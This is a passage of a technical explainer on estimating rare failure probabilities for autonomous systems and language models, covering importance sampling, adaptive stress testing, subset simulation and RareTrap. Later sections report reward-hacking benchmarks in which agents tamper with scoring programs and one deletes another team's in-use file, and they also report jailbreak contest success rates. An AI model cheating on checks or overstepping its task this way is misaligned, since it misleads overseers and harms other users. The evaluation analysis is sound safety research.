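The required sample grows exponentially with D. Increasing D by 1 multiplies the sample by 2.7, and increasing it by 10 multiplies it by 22,000. Divergences add up over independent variables, including those that have no effect on failure. Suppose a proposal shifts 400 such variables, all normal, by a tenth of a standard deviation each. The shifts add 2 to D and multiply the sample by about 7. Shifts of three tenths of a standard deviation add 18 and multiply the sample by about 66 million. A proposal for hundreds of variables therefore has to stay close to the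 reference distribution in every direction that doesn't affect failure, which helps explain why O'Kelly and colleagues set such tight limits.

Before this result, researchers usually calculated sample sizes from the variance, which can greatly overestimate the number needed. A few very large weights dominate the variance, whereas the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the variance is infinite but the divergence is finite, and so is the required sample size.

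The rule is less exact when there are several kinds of failure with very different weights. In the example with the missed negative side, exp(D) is about 3 × 10¹⁹, but seeing a single failure on that side takes about 10²¹ draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) has since given the exact condition for the estimate to converge on the truth as failures become rarer. For almost every failure that occurs in reality, the number of draws must be much larger than the failure's weight divided by p. That ratio is around 10²¹ for 92% of the failures in the example.

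A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can't calculate D or check the exact condition, and so has to decide from the sample when to stop. Testers usually stop when the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this can't be a reliable test. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, and that size is the same however hard the problem is. The size in their proof is enormous, but the test also fails in their simple simulation with up to a million draws.

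They suggest looking instead at the largest weight in the sample as a share of the total weight. If one draw accounts for a large part of the total, the sample is too small. A tester can average this share over repeated samples and increase the sample size until the average is below, say, 1%.

This alternative also fails when the sample misses an important region altogether. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal is equally likely to draw any of a million cases, one of which carries half of the total probability. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that case. If it does, all the weights in the sample are equal, so the largest is only one ten-thousandth of their total, but the estimate is half of what it should be.

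### Dominating points

Arief and colleagues' remedy is to find every region of failure before sampling and put part of the proposal in each. It relies on an older idea from probability theory, the dominating point, which is the most probable failure in its part of the failure region. For standard normal variables, a point a dominates every failure x that satisfies

a · (x − a) ≥ 0

Geometrically, these are the failures beyond the flat boundary that passes through a at right angles to the line from the origin to a. A complete set of dominating points covers every failure. In the example with two tails, the set consists of 5 and −4.5.

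The tester then draws from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point. This works because the weights of failures can't become large. Under a normal distribution centred at a, the weight of x is exp(|a|²/2 − a · x). For every failure that a dominates, the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2), its value at a. Mixing k distributions in equal shares raises this limit by at most a factor of k. In the two-tail example, a mixture of normal distributions centred at 5 and −4.5 needs only about 940 draws for a relative error of 10%.

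Nobody has a formula for a driving system's failure region. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* therefore starts with a set of simulated runs, for instance from a cross-entropy search, and trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. It then adjusts the network's threshold until the region marked as dangerous is certain to contain all the real failures. An optimiser finds the most probable point in that region, removes everything the point dominates, and repeats until nothing is left. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole marked region, which is an upper bound on the failure probability.

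In the car-following test, the network's region had 42 dominating points. A cruder version, in which everything not known to be safe counted as dangerous, had 5,644 and gave a much looser bound. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling.

The guarantee depends on a strong assumption, called orthogonal monotonicity, that if a situation causes a failure, any situation at least as extreme in every variable must cause one too. Under this assumption, a safe run proves that all milder situations are safe. The assumption is plausible when a car follows another that brakes harder and harder, but less so at a crossing, where a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the way before the car arrives. Where the assumption fails, the method may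 still work well, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed.

### Proposals that respond to events

More recent work makes the proposals more flexible. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, choose each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. One of their test systems is a pendulum that a controller balances upright while random forces push it. It can fall to either side. A proposal that ignores the pendulum's position has to favour one side, but one that pushes it further in the direction it already leans produces falls to both sides.

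A small neural network takes the current state of the simulation and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. Each step has a ratio, which is the disturbance's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, and the importance weight of a rollout is the product of these ratios. The network therefore needs to learn a distribution for only one step at a time, even in a rollout of 200 steps.

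Delecki and colleagues tried the method on four systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. They calculated a reference value for each system from 10 million direct simulations, then ran each method ten times with 50,000 simulations per trial. The table shows the average error relative to the reference value and its spread across the trials.

| System | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
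|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Automated car at a pedestrian crossing | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The cross-entropy method found only one of the pendulum's two ways of falling. Its ten estimates agreed closely but were all far too low, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the mistake. At the crossing, its proposal was spread too widely, which may explain why its estimates were 22% too low. The state-dependent proposal removed most of the error in both cases. The reference values have standard errors of about 4 to 7%, so the remaining errors for the pendulum and the car could be due to chance.

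Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, keep the simple proposals but search in a different space. They use a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a complicated distribution into a standard normal one and can reverse the process exactly. After this transformation, a simple proposal may more easily cover failures that lie far apart among the original outcomes. They report better coverage of failures and more efficient sampling on a simulated robot, a racing car taking a corner and an F-16.

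Training the flow took between 100,000 and a million simulations for each system. The method defines the failure region as an ellipsoid around known failures, so it can miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include. Kruse and colleagues suggest engineers could specify the region by hand when failures are too rare to provide enough examples.

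## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

An efficient search can find a system's failures in minutes without estimating its failure probability. Searches concentrate on unusual situations, and most don't calculate how likely those situations are. A system with a long list of failures may therefore fail far less often in use than one with a short list.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure probability

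*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks that testers often confuse. Each simulated run depends on a sequence of disturbances x, such as changes in a pedestrian's pace or errors in sensor readings, and a model of the environment assigns each sequence a probability p(x).

- Falsification means finding any x that makes the system fail.
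- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the x with the highest p(x) among all those that make it fail.
- Failure probability estimation means adding up p(x) over every x that makes it fail.

Suppose that a delivery robot crashes whenever it meets a glass door in low sun, which happens on one trip in 50,000. It also crashes in 3,000 other kinds of situation, each of which occurs on one trip in a million. Any of these 3,001 situations completes the task of falsification. Most-likely failure analysis should return the glass door. The failure probability is

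1/50,000 + 3,000/1,000,000 = 0.302%

The glass door accounts for less than 1% of that total, so an engineer who used its probability as the robot's failure rate would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 150.

Searches also reveal little about how many kinds of failure there are. Delecki and colleagues note that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe. Estimation is harder but can answer all three questions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method that maps where failures lie and how probable they are also finds failures along the way and can then identify the most probable one.

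A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. After 3,000 random trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, but that calculation doesn't apply to situations that a search program chose. Testers can instead measure coverage, which is how thoroughly their tests fill the space of possible situations. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, the size of the largest region containing no test. Filling the space soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five variables takes 100,000 tests, and for 20 variables it takes 10²⁰. This kind of coverage also gives situations that never occur in practice the same importance as those that occur daily.

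### Forty failures in 100 scenarios

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that handles refunds. A search program writes 100 awkward scenarios, and the agent wrongly pays out money in 40 of them. How often the agent will make this mistake in use depends on two numbers the test didn't measure: the share h of real requests that resemble the scenarios, and the failure rate e on all other requests.

failure rate in use = h × 40% + (1 − h) × e

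The same test result is compatible with very different rates.

| Real requests that resemble the scenarios | Failure rate on other requests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 4 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even the 40% may depend on how many versions of each scenario the tester allows. If the program keeps rewriting a scenario until the agent fails, with a limit of ten versions, and each version has a 5% chance of causing a failure, it will find a failure in 40% of scenarios. With a limit of 50 versions, it would find a failure in 92% of scenarios for the same agent.

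Comparisons between systems can also be misleading if the test cases were chosen because one system failed on them. Suppose two agents each fail in 1% of situations, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester collects 100 situations in which the first agent fails and tries them on the second, the second will fail in about one. The first agent will look 100 times worse, although the two are equally reliable.

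### Adaptive stress testing

In most environments, some sequence of events will make any system fail. An oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment, so a search for any failure may find only very unlikely ones. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

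The method trains a second program, the search agent, to control the environment around the system being tested.

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses drawn from a statistical model of American air traffic.
2. At each time step, the search agent chooses the events that chance would normally decide, in this case how each pilot intends to fly. The collision avoidance software reacts, and the aircraft move.
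3. The simulator returns the probability of the chosen events, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the aircraft have come.
4. The search agent receives a reward calculated from these values.
5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning steers the search towards choices that earned high rewards, and the method returns the best run it found.

The reward has three parts:

during the run: ln p(x) for each chosen event

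at the end, after a failure: a fixed bonus

at the end, without a failure: minus the closest distance between the aircraft

The distance guides the search until it finds a collision. After that, the logarithms steer the search towards more likely collisions, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one collision requires events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the logarithms add up to −4.6. A collision requiring events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 scores −8.3, so the search agent learns to prefer the first.

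Lee and colleagues could not read the internal state of the ACAS X prototype, so their search agent chose seeds, the numbers that initialise a random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay a collision exactly. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its runs on promising branches while still trying neglected ones. It simulated each encounter 2,000 times.

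Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. A Federal Aviation Administration evaluation that they cite used nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model and estimated the probability at about 1.7 in 10,000 for a different version of ACAS X. The share of encounters in which the search found a near mid-air collision was about 1,000 times that probability. The software versions differ, but most of the gap is to be expected, because the search program used 2,000 runs per encounter to steer the aircraft towards each other. For the other 82 encounters, nobody could tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

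Several of the collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the roughly five seconds a pilot takes to respond to a first warning, so one of them began to climb from below the other. Other collisions involved unusually fast turns, or pilots who first did the opposite of what the software advised, which Lee and colleagues considered very unlikely in practice. They reported their findings to the developers, and in September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to the existing system.

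The method also gives each failure a likelihood, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of these encounters. That number is a probability density, which can be used to compare one path with another but is not the chance of a collision. Any exact sequence of continuous movements, including an uneventful flight, has a tiny density.

Lee and colleagues extended the method to compare two versions of a system. Their search agent drives two simulators with the same seeds and earns a reward when the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Engineers can use this to search directly for failures that an update may have introduced.

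### Keeping the scenarios realistic

The most likely failure may still be useless to an engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simple simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. In two of the three scenarios, it found a collision by making a pedestrian turn towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the other, the car was at fault because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. An obvious repair was to have the car watch the pavement as well.

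Their remedy for unhelpful results is to count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. The resulting estimate will understate how many people the car hits, because it leaves out collisions in which a pedestrian did something foolish, even though a careful driver often avoids these.

Another option is to restrict the other road users. Corso and colleagues describe work that penalises disturbances for breaking a set of rules, so that adversarial drivers obey traffic laws. This removes many absurd scenarios, but also some realistic ones, such as a driver running a red light.

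The probability term can also keep scenarios realistic, but only to the extent that the model behind it is accurate. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian holds a steady course on average, whether or not a car is coming. They acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on the car's position and on the pedestrian's attention. A collision that is likely under their model could be rare on a real street, because people notice cars and stop.

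Recent methods learn the model of behaviour from recorded traffic. A generative driving simulator is a neural network trained on such recordings to produce new, similar movements for all the vehicles in a scene. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022), Rempe and colleagues search the hidden numbers from which such a network generates traffic for values that lead to a collision, with a penalty for improbable values. A second search checks whether the tested car could have avoided the collision, which helps exclude unhelpful failures without a legal theory of blame. Newer generative simulators, including the British company Wayve's GAIA models, also produce camera images, so testers can look for failures of perception.

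Ordinary driving data contains few crashes, so a network trained on it models dangerous behaviour from less data than any other behaviour. Even if the scenarios look realistic, they don't provide a failure rate. If a search steers the simulator towards collisions, researchers still have to calculate how often the simulator would have produced each one without steering.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

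Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used one tool both to search for failures and to estimate how often they occur. They recorded only whether each run failed, not how severely, so the cross-entropy method would have had nothing to rank until it had collected many failures. In one test, a simulated human figure had to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, a typical version fell once in 110,000 runs, so learning the pattern of its falls directly would have taken more runs than training it.

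However, the figure had fallen far more often early in its training. Uesato and colleagues used those earlier runs to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To look for a failure in the final version, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the figure fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall and the starting situation was the shape of the track.

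| Runs needed (medians for search) | Direct sampling | With the failure predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Standing figure, to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Racing car, to estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Standing figure, to estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

In the last two rows, an estimate had to fall within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. For the standing figure, the predictor let search use thousands of times fewer runs but estimation only 34 times fewer, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for all of them. The savings in time were smaller than the savings in runs. Finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor reduces the speed-up to 61-fold.

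To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which weights the results to correct for the biased choice of tests. Let q(x) be the predicted probability of failure from starting situation x. They drew each situation from the reference distribution and ran it with probability √q(x). Otherwise they skipped it, which took almost no computation. Each observed failure counted as 1/√q(x) failures. The estimate is in effect the weighted number of failures divided by the number of situations drawn, including those skipped.

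Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, with a 4% chance of failure, and the rest have a one-in-a-million chance. The tester runs each situation with a probability equal to the square root of its chance of failure, which is 0.2 for hard situations and 0.001 for easy ones. Out of a million situations drawn, the tester runs about 2,000 of the 10,000 hard ones and 990 of the 990,000 easy ones. The hard ones produce about 80 failures, and each counts five times because only one in five hard situations was run, for a total of 400. The easy ones will probably produce none. The estimate is close to 400 per million, and the true probability is 401 per million. This method takes about 2,990 runs, while direct sampling would need about 134,000 for the same precision.

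The square root appears because chance still affects the outcome after the starting situation is fixed. Uesato and colleagues prove that this choice gives the smallest variance when testers can control only the starting situation. If the starting situation fully determined the outcome, q would always be 0 or 1, and the rule would reduce to the ideal proposal, which draws only failures.

As with any importance sampling, errors in the predictor don't bias the estimate as long as every situation that can fail has some chance of being run, but they can make the estimate very unstable. If one of the "easy" situations in the example failed, it would count as 1,000 failures and more than triple the estimate.

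The method therefore depends on weaker versions failing in ways related to the final version's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the low errors in their estimates show good coverage of the failures. That argument is sound in these tests because they compared the estimates with 5 million and 20 million direct runs. A tester without such a reference could not rule out a kind of failure that both the predictor and the sample had missed. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running direct sampling and using its result if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

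Better estimates also help in choosing between versions. Direct sampling was tried on 50 versions of the standing figure saved during training. By the end of the test it had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The method with the predictor eliminated the weaker ones and led to the choice of a version at least three times as reliable.

### Adversarial traffic with a correction

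Uesato and colleagues altered only the starting situation, while Feng and colleagues altered how other traffic behaved during the run and corrected for that too. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), the surrounding cars in a motorway simulation usually drive normally, following a model fitted to recorded driving. At a few critical moments, one of them becomes much more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the test car.

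Suppose at one such moment a neighbouring driver would normally cut in with probability one in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in two. A run with the cut-in has its weight multiplied by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and a run without it by 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. Wherever the test leaves the traffic's normal probabilities unchanged, the factor is exactly 1. Altering only a few moments therefore keeps the weights manageable, even in a long drive.

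The tester has to identify the critical moments before seeing the car fail. Feng and colleagues estimated which moments were critical using a stand-in model of an automated car, combining how likely a manoeuvre is with how dangerous it would be for the stand-in. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the test will rarely trigger it, and the estimated failure rate may leave out those failures.

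Their later study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the surrounding cars to choose dangerous manoeuvres. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to do this because nearly every moment of driving is safe and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic as if it were there. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic.

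### Automated audits of language models

Search tools for language models work much like adaptive stress testing, with one language model controlling the situation that another faces. One such tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. A researcher describes a concern in plain language, for example that a model might deceive its user to finish a task. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for many kinds of worrying behaviour and picks out the ones people should read.

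Anthropic's Bloom, released that December, takes one behaviour and generates many different scenarios intended to bring it out. It runs them, scores each run, and reports an elicitation rate, the share of runs in which the behaviour was clearly present. Because a program wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, this rate has the same limits as the 40 failures in 100 scenarios, even though it looks like a failure probability. The rate can help compare models on the same kind of provocation.

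Neither tool has an equivalent of the ln p(x) term, which rewards a search for staying close to what actually happens. Traffic engineers can estimate the probability of a cut-in from recordings. An auditor model can make its scenario sound plausible, but that doesn't show whether the scenario would occur once a day or once a century.

Success rates from contests in which people attack models need the same caution. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages in a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026. They broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts, and 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. The 2.8% depends on the participants' skill and persistence as well as the strength of the models, and an ordinary user's messages would succeed far less often.

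### Reading Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026. Its benchmark for reward hacking measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Across the 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

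Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat, which many everyday tasks do not, so a rate of 62.8% does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of the tasks people give it.

The average also gives every scenario equal weight. A model could reach 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Another could reach 4% by cheating in every run on a different scenario and never on the rest. Suppose a company's work resembles the first model's weak scenario 10% of the time and the second model's only 0.01% of the time. At that company, the first model would cheat on 2% of tasks and the second on 0.01%, the reverse of their order in the tracker.

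Sampling error also makes small differences near the top of the list uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the two models behave differently when a shortcut is available. That is useful to a buyer choosing an agent for similar work, even without a rate for real use.

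Other experiments show that such rates depend strongly on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents based on six leading models in teams that shared a record of submitted work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

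Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose for four models. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, compared with only 3.4% in an earlier audit by other researchers.

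The count also depends on how failures are defined and detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses an automated monitor to find such actions, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some. Two cheating rates are comparable only if the tasks, instructions, definition and detection method are the same.

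### What a found failure is good for

Engineers can act on a failure without knowing its probability. The collision at the pedestrian crossing exposed a fault in the car's software and suggested the repair. One reproducible example also disproves a claim that a system never does something, and engineers can add it to the tests that every later version must pass.

For deliberate misuse, the probability of failure under ordinary use may be the wrong quantity to estimate, because attackers search for prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards and can share what they find. A developer who finds and fixes such a prompt first has removed a danger, even if no ordinary user would ever have typed it.

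Search is also often the only practical option. In the standing-figure experiment, a few dozen runs were enough to find a fall, but a useful estimate of how often the figure falls took 15,000 runs, even with the predictor. If an hour of searching still turns up a failure, engineers have little reason to spend weeks measuring the exact failure rate.

But passing old tests can give false reassurance. Uesato and colleagues also tested the finished versions of the standing figure in the starting situations that had caused failures during training. One of the five versions they examined had learned to handle all of those situations, but it could still fall when started in others.

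The number of repairs also doesn't show how much safer a system has become. If engineers repaired the delivery robot's glass-door failure and 40 of its 3,000 rarer ones, its failure probability would fall from 0.302% to 0.296%. If repairing those 40 also removed a cause they shared with 2,000 others, it would fall to about 0.1%. The list of repaired failures would be the same in both cases, so the engineers would have to estimate the failure probability again to find out which had happened.

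## Reaching rare failures in stages

A search can reach a rare failure by building on the runs that came closest to it. Multilevel splitting and subset simulation work the same way, except that the tester also records how improbable each step was. The tester therefore gets a failure probability as well as a collection of failures.

Both methods use a series of milder events, each of which contains the next. For a self-driving car, F₁ might be coming within 10 metres of a pedestrian, F₂ within 5 metres, and so on down to contact. Every run that ends in contact also belongs to all the milder events, so

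P(contact) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(contact given the last milder event)

If six factors are each one in ten, their product is one in a million. A one-in-ten chance is easy to measure with 1,000 runs.

### Six stages of one in ten

The tester rarely knows in advance which distances will give factors of one in ten, so the usual procedure sets them along the way.

1. Draw 1,000 situations from the reference distribution and run the system in each.
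2. Rank the runs by a severity score and keep the worst 100. The mildest of these sets the first threshold.
3. Use the 100 survivors to generate 900 new runs that also reach the threshold, which brings the set back to 1,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the current set are failures.

Each threshold contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimated failure probability, and the last factor is the share of failures in the final set of runs. With five thresholds and 100 failures in the final 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million.

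This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If all the runs in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. Estimating the probability of a failure ten times rarer takes another 900 runs and is slightly less precise, whereas direct sampling would need ten times as many runs. The tutorial *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) gives an example that uses nine thresholds and 9,100 samples to estimate a probability below one in a billion.

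### Where the new runs come from

Multilevel splitting dates to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, according to *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). It suits simulations with random events throughout the run. The simulator saves a checkpoint when a run crosses a threshold, and the tester restarts several copies from there with fresh random numbers, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains. For example, if the checkpoint is saved when a car comes within 10 metres of a pedestrian, the car will come closer in some of the copies. The simulator must be able to save everything it needs to restart.

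Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). In this method, the tester changes the inputs and reruns the system from the beginning. The new inputs come from a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the one before.

Suppose the inputs are standard normal variables. The chain starts at a survivor and nudges each input at random. It always accepts a nudge towards a more probable value, and accepts one towards a less probable value with a probability equal to the new value's density divided by the old value's. For example, a move from 1.0 to 1.5 has a 54% chance of being accepted. The tester then runs the system on the new inputs. If the result falls short of the current threshold, the chain stays where it was and the old run counts again.

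After enough steps, the chain visits situations beyond the threshold in the same proportions as the reference distribution would produce them. The runs therefore need no importance weights, and nobody has to design a proposal distribution by hand. However, neighbouring runs in a chain resemble one another, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent runs.

### When the severity score misleads

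Subset simulation uses the severity score to guide samples towards failure. In an earlier example, a system failed when a standard normal variable went above 5 or below −4.5, and importance sampling aimed at the positive side missed 92% of the failures. If the severity score measures the distance to the nearer of the two limits, subset simulation keeps survivors on both sides and can find both kinds of failure.

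But suppose the score rises steadily on the positive side and gives no warning on the negative side until the system fails. The first 1,000 runs have only a 0.3% chance of including a negative failure. So all 100 survivors nearly always lie on the positive side, and each stage moves further from most of the failures. The estimate ends up near 0.29 in a million, while the true value is 3.7 in a million.

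*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) constructs counterexamples to subset simulation. *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for the statistics program OpenTURNS, warns that some shapes of failure region can keep the method from converging on the true probability, and recommends using what is known about the system's physical behavior.

Good scores exist for driving, such as the minimum time to collision. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) expresses safety rules in a formal language that also gives a graded measure of how close a run came to breaking them.

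### Neural bridge sampling

With a hard threshold, a run that just misses it counts the same as one that was never in danger. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the thresholds with gradual weights. A run that falls short of failure by a distance d gets the weight exp(−βd), and a failure gets a weight of 1. β starts at 0, so all runs count equally, and increases at each stage until nearly all the weight is on failures. The method estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the ratios of total weight between successive stages.

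The Markov chain also uses the gradient of the severity score, which shows what small change to the situation would make the outcome worse. A normalizing flow, the kind of reversible neural network that Kruse and colleagues used, reshapes the space so the chain can move through it more easily.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated every estimate ten times. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared relative errors they report.

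| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1, landing in wind | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2, landing in wind | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

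Splitting worked well for the rockets but did worse than direct sampling for the hill-climbing car. Other researchers had formally proved that this car's controller would succeed from a standing start. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random initial speed, the situations that caused failure formed a region so irregular that ordinary Markov chains moved through it poorly.

The two racing programs had similar average rewards, 903 for program A and 899 for program B, with standard deviations of nearly 50. Yet A was about 2.6 times as likely to have a disastrous race, defined as a reward of 150 or less. The reference rates come from 2 million direct simulations of each program and imply roughly 50 disasters for A and 19 for B, too large a difference to be due to chance. Those rates are still uncertain, and the errors in the last two rows include only the variation between repeated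 estimates.

### RareTrap: stages for language models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied subset simulation to chatbots with a method called RareTrap. This first required making prompts that a Markov chain could change slightly, since text has no obvious equivalent of changing 1.0 to 1.5.

They describe each prompt by 200 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A language model stores every token, or text fragment, as a long list of numbers. A fixed formula turns the 200 numbers into 40 points in the space where a surrogate model stores its tokens. The token nearest to each point becomes one fragment of the prompt, and the 40 fragments go to the tested model as plain text. This defines a precise distribution over prompts, but the fragments need not form a sentence.

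RareTrap needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. Eshra and colleagues studied two behaviours that waste computing power:

- Excessive length, with a severity score equal to the number of tokens generated. The threshold was usually 20,000.
- Repetition, with a score of 1 − D₂D₃D₄. D₂ is the share of two-token sequences in the answer that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the shares for three and four tokens. The threshold was 0.99, which an answer reaches if only about a fifth of its sequences of each length are distinct.

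For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the threshold for length was 6,000 tokens. The longest tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 492 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243, and 23.3% of the final set reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.33 in 10,000

from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have had a 42% chance of finding no such answer.

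At high reasoning effort, Claude had an estimated 0.0335% probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting was 1.3%, and in nearly every such case the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude, which suggests that the prompts were very unlike ordinary requests.

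The ten open models varied far more. With the same surrogate, the probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded that length on all 200 prompts it received.

### How far to trust RareTrap's estimates

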